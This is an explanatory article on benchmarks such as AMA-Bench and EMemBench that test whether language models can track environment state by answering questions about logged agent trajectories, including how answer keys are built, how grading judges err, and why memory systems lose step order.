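# Question-answering over interaction trajectories as a test of state tracking in language-model agents

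## What a logged agent episode contains and what state tracking means

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a language model choose actions in an environment such as a website, database, code repository or game. After each action, the environment returns some text, which the model reads before choosing the next action. The program usually keeps a log of the exchange. A few benchmarks give a language model the log of a finished episode and ask questions about it, such as where an object ended up or why the attempt failed. They test whether the model can track the state of the environment, which is everything true of it at a given moment, including whatever never appeared on the screen. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions into four types: what happened when, what was possible, what changed, and what happened overall.

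### An episode with a key and a drawer

Here is a short invented episode from a text game. The agent's task is to leave the brass key in the study drawer.

| Step | Action | Observation | Where the key is | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | look | Kitchen. A closed box. Your hands are empty. | box | locked |
| 1 | open box | Inside are a brass key and a coin. | box | locked |
| 2 | take key | You take the key. | hand | locked |
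| 3 | go east | Study. A locked drawer. | hand | locked |
| 4 | unlock drawer with key | You unlock the drawer. | hand | unlocked, closed |
| 5 | open drawer | The drawer is empty. | hand | open |
| 6 | go west | Kitchen. | hand | open |
| 7 | put key in box | You put the key in the box. | box | open |
| 8 | go east | Study. | box | open |
| 9 | put key in drawer | You are not carrying the key. | box | open |

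At step 5, the agent was standing in front of the open drawer, holding the key, and needed one more action to succeed. It then went to the kitchen, left the key there, and came back without it.

A step, which some papers call a "turn", is one action and the observation that followed it. The trajectory is the ordered record of the episode, starting with the task and followed by every step. The first three columns of the table come from the log, and the other two come from the backend, the program that runs the game and holds its true state. Many logs also include the agent's reasoning. *BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging trained agents, follows the common ReAct format, in which the model writes out some reasoning before it acts, so it treats each step as an observation, a piece of reasoning and an action. Reasoning text needs care as evidence because it can be wrong about the game's state.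 If the agent had written "I still have the key" at step 8, the log would have recorded its words accurately, but the statement would have been false.

### The hidden state and the history

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building where many corridors look the same. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations. A transition rule P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. An observation rule O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. A POMDP also has a reward, which matters for choosing actions but hardly at all for reading a log.

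Write sₜ for the state just after step t, aₜ for the action at that step and oₜ for the observation. Then

sₜ ~ P(· | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) and oₜ ~ O(· | sₜ, aₜ),

where "~" means "drawn from". The word "Markov" refers to the first rule: the next state depends on the present state and the action, and on nothing earlier. In the key game both rules are deterministic, so each action has exactly one result. The numbering matters more than it seems to. Whether the agent could put the key in the drawer at step 9 depends on s₈, the state that step 8 left behind. Papers differ on where they start counting.

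The agent never receives sₜ. What it has is the history

hₜ = (x, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ),

where x is the task instruction. The latest observation alone won't do. The agent arrives in the study at step 3 and again at step 8, and neither observation mentions the key, yet the first time it has the key in its hand and the second time it doesn't. As Kaelbling and colleagues put it for their robot, an agent that maps the current observation straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. It needs a memory of earlier actions and observations to tell those places apart.

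Their smallest example shows how much a history can add. Four squares lie in a row, with the goal in the third, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal. The probabilities for squares one, two and four are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has seen the same blank square twice and is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end. The calculation behind this is

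b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where b is the old set of probabilities (the "belief state"), b′ the new one, and T(s, a, s′) the chance that action a leads from s to s′. In words: push the old probabilities through the transition rule, weight each result by how well it fits the observation, and rescale so that everything sums to one.

State tracking means inferring the state sₜ from the history hₜ. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, describe it less formally as keeping track of the state that governs a number of entities. Under either description, it requires the history and some knowledge of the rules. For example, the text of step 8 doesn't place the key in the box, so a reader has to infer its location from step 7 and the assumption that keys stay where people put them.

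Answering questions about a finished log can require more than state tracking, because some questions are about when things happened. A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has it, further details about the past add no information about the present state. The agent could therefore discard its log and still have everything it needs to act. But it could not then say at which step it unlocked the drawer, because s₉ includes the open drawer but not when it was unlocked. Question answering also requires less than state tracking in one respect, because the reader of a complete log has hindsight. At step 0 the agent had no way to know that the box held a key, but anyone who has read step 1 knows it.

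### Four types of question

Each of the four types fits the key episode.

| Type | Name in AMA-Bench's results | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal inference | Recall | What did the agent do between step 3 and step 6? | It unlocked the drawer (step 4) and opened it (step 5). |
| State dependency | Causal Inference | Could the agent put the key in the drawer at step 9? Why or why not? | No. It had left the key in the kitchen box at step 7. |
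| State update | State Updating | How did the location of the key change? | From the box to the agent's hand at step 2, and back to the box at step 7. |
| State abstraction | State Abstraction | Why did the episode fail? | The agent reached the open drawer with the key, carried the key away again and returned without it. |

Temporal inference questions are about what happened at which step, in what order, or between two steps. State dependency questions are about whether an action was possible in some state, or which earlier condition an event depended on. State update questions are about how something changed, or what its value was at a given step. State abstraction questions require a summary, for example of milestones, loops, or the reason for a failure.

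The table has a second column because Zhao and colleagues use two sets of names for the same four categories, one in their definitions and score tables and the other in their worked examples. The names from the examples are more informative. "Causal Inference" in particular suggests statistically estimating the effect of an intervention, but many of the questions under that heading only require checking a precondition. The types also depend on one another. Answering the step 9 question in the table requires first knowing where the key was, which is what a state update question tests.

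### How such a test runs

A long log may not fit into a model's prompt, and even when it fits, the model may read it badly. These problems have led to interest in memory systems, software that stores a trajectory in some processed form and fetches parts of it when a question arrives. Zhao and colleagues describe a memory system by two operations. Build turns the history into a stored memory m, which might be a summary, a table of facts, a graph or a searchable index. Retrieve takes m and a question q and returns a context c, and a language model then answers from q and c alone, so it can't use anything that Build drops. For example, if the memory of the key episode consists of "the agent unlocked the drawer, then put the key back in the box", the model lacks the information to answer a question about the coin.

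The usual comparison is a long-context baseline, a model that gets the trajectory directly in its prompt, without a memory system. The name is slightly misleading, because when a trajectory is too long for the model, Zhao and colleagues keep the beginning and end and cut the middle.

Answers are free text, so a grader must decide whether "in the kitchen, inside the box" matches the reference answer "box". In AMA-Bench, a language model (Qwen3-32B) judges each response using the question and the reference answer, and returns only yes or no.

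The evaluation is offline. The memory system reads the full log once and builds its memory. Each question is then asked separately against that same fixed memory, so no answer affects a later one. The model under test takes no actions, so it never has to decide where to look next or deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes. Often a different model produced the log.

### From toy stories to agent logs

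Questions about changing states are older than language-model agents. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced twenty sets of toy questions called bAbI. A small simulation, built like a text adventure, moved characters and objects around, and a program turned the events into a story and took the answers from the simulation. In one example, John picks up the apple, goes to the office, then goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The answer to "Where was the apple before the kitchen?" is the office. The stories used a vocabulary of about 150 words. *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018) collected 488 human-written paragraphs about processes such as photosynthesis. For each paragraph, annotators filled in a grid with the location of every participant after every sentence (water goes from soil to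 roots to leaf). Systems that had done well on synthetic stories barely beat a baseline of guessing the most common answer. One of the paper's new models completed its grid by assuming that things stay as they are unless the text gives a reason to think otherwise, and the same rule of inertia implies that the key is still in the box at steps 8 and 9.

In *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019), an agent had to gather information by acting. It had up to 80 steps to explore a text game before it answered a question about where an object was, whether it existed or what properties it had. For the questions about properties, objects had made-up names, so that an agent could not rely on already knowing, for example, that apples are edible. To find out whether a "ghargh" was edible, it had to find one and try eating it.

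Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, returned to plain text, partly because they doubted an earlier result. That experiment had decoded the states of beakers from a language model's internal activations with about 75% accuracy. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial because the beaker either still had its initial contents or ended up empty, often after a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". Accuracy on the remaining cases was 3.1%. Their own test describes seven boxes, applies up to twelve operations that put in, remove or move objects, and asks what a given box contains. Among the models they prompted, only the GPT-3.5 family, which had trained on large amounts of code, could do this to any real degree. The accuracy of these models fell as more operations affected the box, to somewhat over 25% after seven.

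Language models have largely overcome that weakness on short texts. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used brief stories with up to four objects moving between up to four places. Two models with about 70 billion parameters had near-perfect accuracy throughout. Human readers, who worked under time limits and answered in their own words, fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest ones they saw. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that models do the boxes task by gathering the relevant facts once the query appears, rather than by updating a representation of the boxes as they read.

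Zhao and colleagues point out that logs of real agents contain tables, JSON data, HTML and program code, much of it output from tools the agent called, whereas the older tests used short English sentences. The trajectories from existing agent tasks in their benchmark average 73 steps and about 57,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the boxes test has at most twelve operations.

An action in a log is also only an attempt. In the bAbI stories and the boxes test, the generating program allowed only valid moves, so a reader could assume that every sentence described something that happened. Actions could already fail in text games, and they often fail in agent logs. In one game from AMA-Bench, the agent tries to put a lampshade on a table at step 60, learns that it has to pick the lampshade up first, and issues the same command again at step 64. A reader who assumes that every action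 succeeded will wrongly place the lampshade on the table, just as they will place the brass key in the drawer at step 9.

The agent itself causes many of the changes. *TrajLong* (2026) uses the logs of coding agents to build questions about what a file contained at some point and where those contents came from. When the agent writes a whole file, the log includes the new contents in full, but files may change without any trace in the text when the agent runs a shell command or hands work to a second agent. The method records such steps as risks to the answer key.

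## How logged episodes are turned into questions with known answers

In the episode with the key and the drawer, anyone can write a question and look up the answer, because two columns of the table give the true state after every step. Most logs don't include the true state, so benchmark makers can either have people read the log and work out the answers, or run the environment themselves, save its state at every step and have a program compute the answers. AMA-Bench contains one set of questions of each kind. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only computed answers.

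### Questions written by people

For the human-written set, Zhao and colleagues took 208 trajectories from existing agent benchmarks in six domains, favouring longer ones. Different models produced the logs, such as GPT-4.1 for web browsing and Claude Sonnet 4 for software repair, except in the household domain, where the logs are expert demonstrations.

| Domain | Trajectories | Questions | Mean steps | Mean tokens |
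|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 51 | 612 | 22 | 6,049 |
| Open-ended research with tools | 30 | 360 | 41 | 288,651 |
| Websites | 31 | 372 | 25 | 34,265 |
| Games | 30 | 360 | 150 | 14,909 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 30 | 360 | 130 | 26,306 |
| Software repair | 36 | 432 | 103 | 19,296 |
| All | 208 | 2,496 | 73 | 57,506 |

The research logs run to nearly a million tokens and raise the mean log length from about 18,500 tokens to 57,506. A game log has six times as many steps as a website log but less than half the text, so its reader has more small changes to follow and less text to search.

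Zhao and colleagues had no access to the backends of these environments. Graduate-level annotators with research experience in language-model agents read each log and wrote twelve questions about it, following shared guidelines. They produced 839 temporal inference questions, 596 state dependency questions, 647 state update questions and 414 state abstraction questions. The mix varies by domain. Temporal questions make up 212 of the 432 software questions but only 61 of the 360 household questions, where 150 are about state updates. A system that does better on software than on household tasks may therefore just be better at temporal questions.

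The main safeguard is a rule that the log must contain explicit, unambiguous evidence for the answer. In one website episode, the agent has to star the eight most-starred repositories on GitLab, a site for sharing code. It keeps typing new search terms without clearing the box, so the terms run together. An annotator asked at which step the page title first reads "most starred repositoriesstars" and which action caused that, and anyone with the log can check the answer.

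A second annotator then reviewed every annotated trajectory. Zhao and colleagues call this a sanity check and don't report how often the two annotators disagreed, so it is hard to know how many errors the review caught. A reviewer who reads the proposed answer first is also likely to miss errors that someone answering from scratch would find.

### Questions computed from a backend

The computed set has 1,200 questions about two simulated environments. TextWorld generates text games much like the one with the key. BabyAI puts an agent in a grid of rooms containing coloured keys, balls and boxes, and describes in words what is in view. The experimenter chooses a random seed and difficulty settings, such as grid size, the number of rooms and the length of the instruction chain, and a program builds a world from them. Larger worlds take longer to solve, so the settings also control the length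 of the log. There are 240 questions at each of five lengths: 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens.

Because the program knows the whole state, it can work out the best sequence of actions, including actions that depend on things the agent has not seen yet. A log of perfect play would lack the detours and failed attempts of a real one, so Zhao and colleagues mix in random actions at an adjustable rate. Another setting controls how wordy the observations are. In one BabyAI log they published, the agent has to put a purple key next to a green key. It declares itself done on each of the first three steps and has not completed the task when the episode ends after 392 steps.

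The program then reads the saved state and fills in questions and answers. With each question it stores the evidence steps, the smallest set of steps that contains everything needed for the answer. Zhao and colleagues call this set the "needle". The program draws the evidence from early, middle and late parts of the log, so a model can't do well just by reading one part carefully. After a quality check, it keeps temporal, dependency, update and abstraction questions in a ratio of 4:3:3:2.

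For example, one BabyAI question asks which object is no longer visible after the agent moves at step 1. At step 0 the agent sees a yellow box, a purple box and a green ball, and at step 1 it sees only the yellow box and the green ball. The answer is the purple box, and the evidence steps are 0 and 1, since neither observation is enough alone. To diagnose a wrong answer, an experimenter can give the model only those two steps. If it still answers wrongly, the cause can't be a failure to find the relevant steps in the log.

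Some questions are hard to tie to a small set of evidence steps. Suppose the question is whether the agent with the brass key could put it in the drawer at step 9. The evidence includes step 7, where the agent leaves the key in the box, but also step 8, which shows that the agent didn't pick it up again. A model that receives only step 7 has to assume this. For a question about how often the agent performed each action, the evidence is the whole log.

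Li and colleagues apply the same approach to fifteen text adventures, most of them classics such as the Zork series, run through an interface called Jericho. They also use Crafter, a survival game in which the agent sees a small picture of its surroundings. The agent under test first plays for up to 200 steps, and the program then writes questions about that episode, so different agents usually get different questions. In another version, every system answers questions about the same log. At each step the program saves the action, the observation and structured data, such as the location and inventory in a text game, or the map and the agent's position and health in Crafter. It indexes what happened at each step and, separately, notable events such as the first time the agent gained an item.

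The questions come from 39 templates for the text games and 37 for Crafter. For each episode, the program uses each template at most twice and adds some questions that have no answer, for a total of about 80.

### A template at work

One of the text-game templates, applied below to the key episode as an illustration, reads "After first obtaining '{item}', what is your location {delta} step(s) later?"

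1. The program looks for possible evidence steps. The index of events contains one gain, the brass key at step 2. If the program picks a delay of three steps, the evidence steps are 2 and 5.
2. It checks that the question has an answer. The agent must have obtained the item, and the later step must exist. A delay of eight steps would point to step 10, but the log ends at step 9, so the program would discard that version.
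3. It fills in the blanks: "After first obtaining 'brass key', what is your location 3 steps later?"
4. It reads the location saved for step 5, which is the study, and stores that as the answer. No language model takes part in this.

A language model may then reword the question for variety. The program has already computed the answer, which stays correct as long as the rewording keeps the question's meaning. An automatic check rejects any version that changes a number or a game term. As Li and colleagues describe it, however, the check has no rule against replacing "before" with "after", which would produce a well-formed question with the wrong answer.

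### Questions with no answer

Suppose the program fills the same template with the coin. The agent saw the coin in the box at step 1 but never took it, so there is no moment three steps after it first obtained the coin, and the correct response is "not answerable". A system that replies "the study" has found the right part of the log but missed that the agent never took the coin. Li and colleagues produce such questions by deliberately breaking a template's conditions, using items, places and events that would be plausible in the game or that appear somewhere in the same episode.

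A memory system that has kept almost nothing can still score well on unanswerable questions, because it will often report that it can't answer. The memory system Mem0, running on GPT-5.1, got 92.1% on the unanswerable text-game questions and 8.7% on those that required combining two facts. Li and colleagues therefore report an F1 score alongside accuracy. Precision P is the average score on the questions that the system tried to answer, recall R is the average score on the questions that have an answer, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If 10 of 80 questions had no answer, a system that refused all 80 would have an accuracy of 12.5% and an F1 of zero.

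### What each method can ask

People can ask about anything they can work out from the log. In the GitLab episode, an annotator asked why keyword search failed to reproduce the "Most stars" ordering. The ordering exists only on the Explore page, and search only matches text. To produce that question, a program would need a template for it and a rule for computing the answer. Li and colleagues write that their templates for spatial and temporal reasoning need detailed knowledge of each game and careful checking, which makes adding new environments laborious.

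People can't settle a question if the log doesn't contain enough information to answer it. One Crafter question asks how many different trees the player encountered. A tree can leave the picture and reappear later, so adding up the trees in each frame overcounts them. The program has the full 64-by-64 map and the player's position at every step. It combines all the areas that were ever in view, allows for changes the player made, and counts 18 trees. The tested model's reply was that the question was not answerable, because it couldn't tell one tree from another without coordinates. Li and colleagues maintain that it can be answered by combining the pictures and movements into a single map.

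That disagreement points to a weakness of computed questions. The backend supplies a true answer, but a reader may not be able to work it out from the log. The annotators' evidence rule addresses this problem, and a question generator needs an equivalent.

Only a backend can give the truth about state that never appears in the log. Zhao and colleagues give "What is the current hidden state of Object X at step Y?" as a typical question form on their conference poster. An annotator could ask that about a closed environment only if some observation revealed the answer, as step 1 of the key episode reveals what was in the box at step 0. The same holds for actions the agent never tried. Jericho can list the valid commands at a given step, whereas an annotator has to infer them from the rules. A middle option for some logs is a program that rebuilds part of the state by replaying recorded actions,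 as *TrajLong* does with file edits.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

Li and colleagues score answers by fixed rules. Whole numbers must match exactly. For most text answers, the score depends on the edit distance d, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer p into the reference g:

s(g, p) = 1 − d(g, p) / max(|g|, |p|),

where |g| and |p| are the lengths of the two texts. A value of 0.5 or below counts as zero. The rule is cheap and anyone can reproduce it, but it knows nothing about meaning. If the reference is "box" and the answer is "in the kitchen box", then d is 15, the longer text has 18 characters, and the correct answer scores zero. If the reference is "You unlock the drawer." and the answer is "You lock the drawer.", the score is 0.91. Some of the people who took the test as a comparison group lost marks this way. One wrote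 "a maze of little twisting passages" where the reference was the game's full sentence about the maze.

AMA-Bench uses a model judge that can grade paraphrased answers. It marks each answer yes or no based on whether it is factually correct, complete and relevant. To check the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 300 answers from GPT-5.2, 50 from each domain, and had at least two people mark each one. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 278 answers (92.67%). It passed 7 answers that people had rejected and failed 15 that people had accepted.

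The judge passed 7.4% of the wrong answers and failed 7.3% of the right ones. If those rates held for every system, one with a true accuracy of p would score about 0.074 + 0.853p. A system with a true accuracy of 20% would score about 24%, and one at 80% would score about 76%, so the judge would understate the differences between systems. But the rates may not hold for other systems, because all 300 answers came from one strong model, and a weak memory system probably makes different mistakes, including more vague answers.

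A language-model judge has accepted vague wrong answers on another benchmark. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, the small model usually used to judge answers on LoCoMo, a widely used test of memory for long conversations. The auditors wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. Most of the answers it accepted mentioned the topic but left out the details. AMA-Bench uses a different judge and different instructions, so the 62.81% figure doesn't apply to it, but its check on 300 ordinary answers did not test deliberately wrong, on-topic ones.

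Zhao and colleagues also compared their judge, Qwen3-32B, with four others. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers, GPT-5.2 on 91.8%, Claude-4.6 on 88.8% and DeepSeek-v3.2 on 84.7%. Their documentation for the benchmark's code lists the share of answers that each judge passed: 48.8% for Qwen3-32B, 39.9% for Claude-4.6, 39.1% for GPT-5.4, 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 33.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2. These two sets of figures can't come from the same answers. If two judges disagree on 8.2% of answers, their pass rates can differ by at most 8.2 points, but those of Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 differ by 13.3.

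The documentation calls the official judge, Qwen3-32B, lenient. In one of its examples, a question about Crafter asks why it mattered that the agent had gained wood. The reference answer is that the agent needs wood to build a workbench, which it needs to make any other tool. The tested answer mentioned the tools but left out the workbench. Qwen3-32B accepted it and Claude-4.6 did not. But Qwen3-32B was slightly strict compared with people, passing 197 of 300 answers where people passed 205. People may be lenient about such omissions too. Scores from different judges shouldn't be compared. AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard* avoids that problem by publishing users' results only after its own model judge has marked them.

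### Errors in the answer keys

A judge of this kind can't detect a wrong reference answer, because it compares responses only with the reference and not with the log. Several examples in Zhao and colleagues' appendix have wrong reference answers, all in the computed set.

The clearest case of a wrong reference answer is from TextWorld. The question describes the state at step 27, including an empty inventory and a teal keycard marked "[I]", and asks whether the agent can drop the keycard. The reference answer is no, because the inventory is empty. But "I" stands for the inventory, so the question contradicts itself. The agent could in fact have dropped the keycard, based on the rest of the example. It starts with a loaf of bread, a keycard, a mouse and a synthesizer, and another reference answer about the same episode lists every later change. By step 27 the agent has put down the mouse and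 the bread but still has the keycard and the synthesizer.

A system that followed the keycard through the log would answer yes and be marked wrong, while one that read only the words "Inventory: empty" would answer no and be marked right. An error like this therefore not only adds noise but also favours the system that did less tracking.

Two reference answers in the same example also omit actions. One lists the actions from step 37 to step 41 but leaves out step 39. The other is a tally of all the actions in the 80-step episode, but it adds up to only 73 and leaves out "go north" and "go south", both of which are in the log. The tally has exactly fifteen entries, which suggests that the program cut off the list there. A complete and correct answer would not match either reference.

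One question in the BabyAI example is which object is no longer visible after the agent moves at step 10. The reference answer is ". Walls border the area". When nothing is in view, BabyAI's observation reads "In your view: . Walls border the area", and the program seems to have treated the text after the colon as an object, although no object had disappeared. According to another reference answer, the agent picked up an item at step 4, but the answer doesn't include the item's name. The agent had nothing in view at step 3, and a further question about the same episode describes the inventory as empty at step 6. Most likely the agent tried to pick something up and failed, and the program counted the attempt as a success.

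The human-written GitLab examples contain no contradiction of this sort, but the log they use is easy to misread. Each row seems to pair an action with the page the agent saw before acting. For example, the click on "Explore" is in row 0 with the dashboard page, and the Explore page appears in row 1. The reference answer therefore attributes the garbled title in row 15 to the typing in row 14. However, the prompt for AMA-Agent, Zhao and colleagues' own memory system, describes each observation as coming after the action in its row. A system that followed this description would attribute the title to the typing in row 15 and be marked wrong.

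EMemBench may have similar problems. Li and colleagues print a list of places from one game in which "Great Cavern" appears as "GreCavern" and "Dragon Room" as "Drag", apparently because the program removes "at", "on" and "room" even inside other words. This doesn't affect questions about how many places the agent visited. But if "Drag" were used as a reference answer, the correct reply "Dragon Room" would score zero under the edit-distance rule. In Crafter, the printed procedure for finding the shortest route to a target at a given step uses the episode's final map when saved maps are available. If the agent dug through rock later, the reference route could pass through a tunnel that didn't exist at that step.

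Neither team reports how often its answer keys are wrong. Four of the eight computed examples that Zhao and colleagues print have a definite fault and a fifth probably has one, but eight examples picked for an appendix are too few and too selective to give a good estimate of the error rate across 1,200 questions, and they provide no evidence about the 2,496 that people wrote. Li and colleagues examined a number of wrong answers and traced none of them to a badly made question. People given the text-game logs and a minute per question answered only 65.6% correctly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and to slips in searching, counting and formatting, which is plausible, but errors in the key may also have contributed.

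The effect on a score is easy to write down. Suppose a fraction e of the reference answers are wrong. A system gives the true answer to a fraction p of the questions and happens to match a wrong reference with probability r. If errors are equally common among easy and hard questions, its score is

(1 − e)p + er.

Penfield Labs audited LoCoMo's reference answers, which gives an estimate of e, the share that are wrong. It found errors in 99 of the 1,540 references, or 6.4%, so a perfect system that never matched a wrong reference would score 93.6%. One reference identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation contains only a photo captioned "a red sports car". Penfield Labs compares its figure with an earlier study of ten machine-learning benchmarks, which found errors in 3.3% of labels on average.

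Some of these errors are easy to find automatically. *AgentSuite*, a 2026 paper on auditing agent benchmarks, traces many faults to mismatches between parts of a task, such as the request, the environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules. It combines rule-based checks with a language model's review and reports that flawed tasks can change the outcome of an evaluation. A simple rule-based check would have caught the keycard question, which lists an item in an inventory described as empty.

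## Temporal inference questions: what happened when

Temporal inference questions treat the log as a numbered list of steps. They ask which event occurred at a given position, where a given event falls in the list, or how several entries relate. Zhao and colleagues define the category only as identifying "temporal and sequential information", a description that covers at least five forms of question.

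| Form | Question about the key episode | Answer | Least computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event at a step | What did the agent do at step 6? | It went west. | Look up one entry |
| Step of an event | At which step did the agent first go east? | Step 3 | Scan until the first match |
| Order of two events | Which came first, unlocking the drawer or opening the box? | Opening the box | Scan until either one turns up |
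| Events between two steps | What did the agent do between steps 5 and 8? | It went west (6) and put the key in the box (7). | Read every entry in the range |
| Change between neighbouring observations | What went out of view at step 6? | The drawer | Compare two entries |

Answering "no" to a question can require more reading than answering "yes". To establish that the agent did not take the coin before entering the study, a reader has to check every entry up to that point.

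Some questions combine these forms. Li and colleagues ask, for example, which action the agent took two steps after the first step whose reasoning mentions "out". The reader has to find that step, 79, and then look up step 81, where the agent went north. The tested system replied that the question was unanswerable, because it had only snippets of the log and couldn't tell which action belonged to which step. People also make mistakes on these questions. Asked after which step the inventory first contained a jewel, one person with the log open answered 179, when the correct answer was 66.

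In range questions, it is unclear whether "between" includes the end points. The table above excludes them, but AMA-Bench's computed answer to a question about what happened "between step 37 and step 41" includes both. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists its own system's errors on the human-written questions, and one was reading "between Step 6 and Step 9" as including both ends. The benchmark's human-written questions and those with computed answers therefore seem to follow different conventions, at least some of the time.

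Language models can answer most questions about what happened when if they have the text. Yang and colleagues wrote a script that generated questions from AMA-Bench's household and software logs and took the answers from the raw text. With the full log in its prompt, Qwen3-32B found the first "examine" action in 96.2% of the household logs and the last "take" in 93.3%. It did somewhat worse at listing every "open" action in the first half of the log (83.3%). The software logs were all too long for the prompt, so the test left out the middle of each one. With these shortened logs, the model found the first file creation in 50.0% of cases and the last change to the most-edited file in 41.7%. Each figure comes from only 26 to 36 questions, but the gap between the two domains is large. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the software failures to the missing text.

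### Which forms need the state

The first four forms don't require state tracking if the events are actions in the log. A person or a short script could answer them by matching words, without understanding what the objects are.

AMA-Bench's GitLab question, about when the garbled page title first appears and what caused it, is almost as simple. A reader compares the given string with at most three titles, from steps 14 to 16, then goes back one entry from the match to find the typing that caused it. The reference answer adds that the agent typed without clearing the earlier query. Only this detail concerns the state, since the reader has to know that the search box still contained the old words.

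Questions about what went out of view can sometimes be answered without tracking the state, even though they are always about the state. If Vₜ is the set of objects in view after step t, the answer is Vₜ₋₁ \ Vₜ, the objects in view after step t−1 but not after step t. In the BabyAI example with the purple box, the log lists everything in view at steps 0 and 1, so the reader can subtract one list from the other. The reader also has to check the action, because an object can disappear from view when the agent picks it up. For the faulty BabyAI question about step 10, the same subtraction gives an empty set.

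A memory system may have compared the observations in advance. In the purple-box example, Zhao and colleagues print a stored note recording that the box is "no longer in sight" at step 1. A model that receives this note can copy the answer instead of having to compare the two observations itself.

The key episode is harder, because its observations don't list everything in view. Suppose the question is what went out of view when the agent entered the study at step 3. The observation at step 2 is only "You take the key," so comparing it with the one at step 3 wouldn't show that the agent left behind an open box with a coin in it. The reader has to remember the box from step 0 and the coin from step 1, and assume that neither has moved. The question therefore requires state tracking, even though it has the same form as the BabyAI one.

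Durations work the same way. One of Li and colleagues' templates asks how many consecutive steps the agent stayed in a location after first entering it. When the location is the study, the answer is three (steps 3, 4 and 5), but the observations at steps 4 and 5 don't name the room, so a reader has to assume that the agent stays there until it moves. The log extracts that Li and colleagues print for their text games give the location at every step, so answering the question only requires counting repeated labels.

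### Why memory systems lose step numbers

Many memory systems search by similarity. An embedding model converts each stored passage, and later the question, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then returns the passages closest to the question. This works reasonably well for a question about a brass key but badly for "What did the agent do at step 6?", because the relevant entry consists of "go west" and "Kitchen", and the question mentions neither. Adding the step number to each passage helps only a little, because an embedding model gives "step 6" and "step 16" almost the same list.

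Words like "first" and "last" cause a related problem. According to the answer key, the agent in AMA-Bench's TextWorld example tries to put the lampshade on the table 18 times in 80 steps. Those 18 entries are nearly identical, so ranking by similarity doesn't favor the earliest, and a system that returns five of them may well miss it.

Summaries also lose step numbers. "The agent unlocked the drawer, then put the key back in the box" shows which event came first, but it can't be used to look up the step at which either happened. Some systems lose the events too. Mem0 stores facts that a language model extracts from text. When Zhao and colleagues tested it, it extracted four facts from a few sentences in which a man introduces himself, including his dog's name, but none from fifteen steps of a household log.

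Keeping the original log doesn't help if the system never reads it. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) describes systems that store the full record but answer from a compact note selected by similarity. If the note lacks the step-level detail, the model cannot make a second request for it. Zhao and colleagues' AMA-Agent allows a second request, and its instructions let the model specify turns by number, such as "turns 5 to 10". It used this route for 10% of a sample of 200 questions.

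Yang and colleagues' memory system stores every step verbatim under its original number. When a question names a step, the system fetches that entry directly, and it removes the number from the question before searching for matching words. With Qwen3-32B, it answered 72.2% of AMA-Bench's human-written temporal questions correctly, compared with 65.2% for the long-context baseline, 39.0% for similarity search and 36.4% for a running summary. Fetching steps by number probably explains only part of this lead, because the similarity search gave the model five short passages, while Yang and colleagues' system could give it up to 26,000 tokens.

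### External memory on conversations and on games

Li and colleagues report that external memory improves scores on temporal questions about conversations but lowers them on temporal questions about games. They tested three memory systems: Mem0, LangMem (a toolkit for extracting and searching memories) and A-MEM (which writes notes and links them). They compared each system's score on each question type with that of a baseline on the same benchmark, which they describe as in-context prompting, with the history in the prompt and no external memory. On LoCoMo, which tests memory for long conversations, the three systems scored between 16.7 and 34.9 points above the baseline on temporal questions. On fifteen text games, with Qwen3-32B as the model, they scored between 7.1 and 13.9 points below it.

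Their explanation is that LoCoMo's temporal questions mostly require building a timeline from facts that a system can retrieve one at a time. The game questions more often depend on the exact order of steps, with the evidence spread over many partial observations. Compression and imperfect retrieval blur that order.

This is plausible, but the LoCoMo half of the comparison uses ChatGPT's own memory feature as its baseline, rather than a model reading the conversation. Li and colleagues list nine gains on LoCoMo, for three systems and three types of question. All nine match, to the hundredth of a point, differences between rows of a table in *Mem0* (2025), the paper that introduced the system of that name. The baseline row is labeled "OpenAI". For that row, ChatGPT wrote memories of each conversation, and the answers came from those memories alone. Its temporal score was only 14.04, mainly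 because most of the memories had no timestamps, even though the prompt had asked for them.

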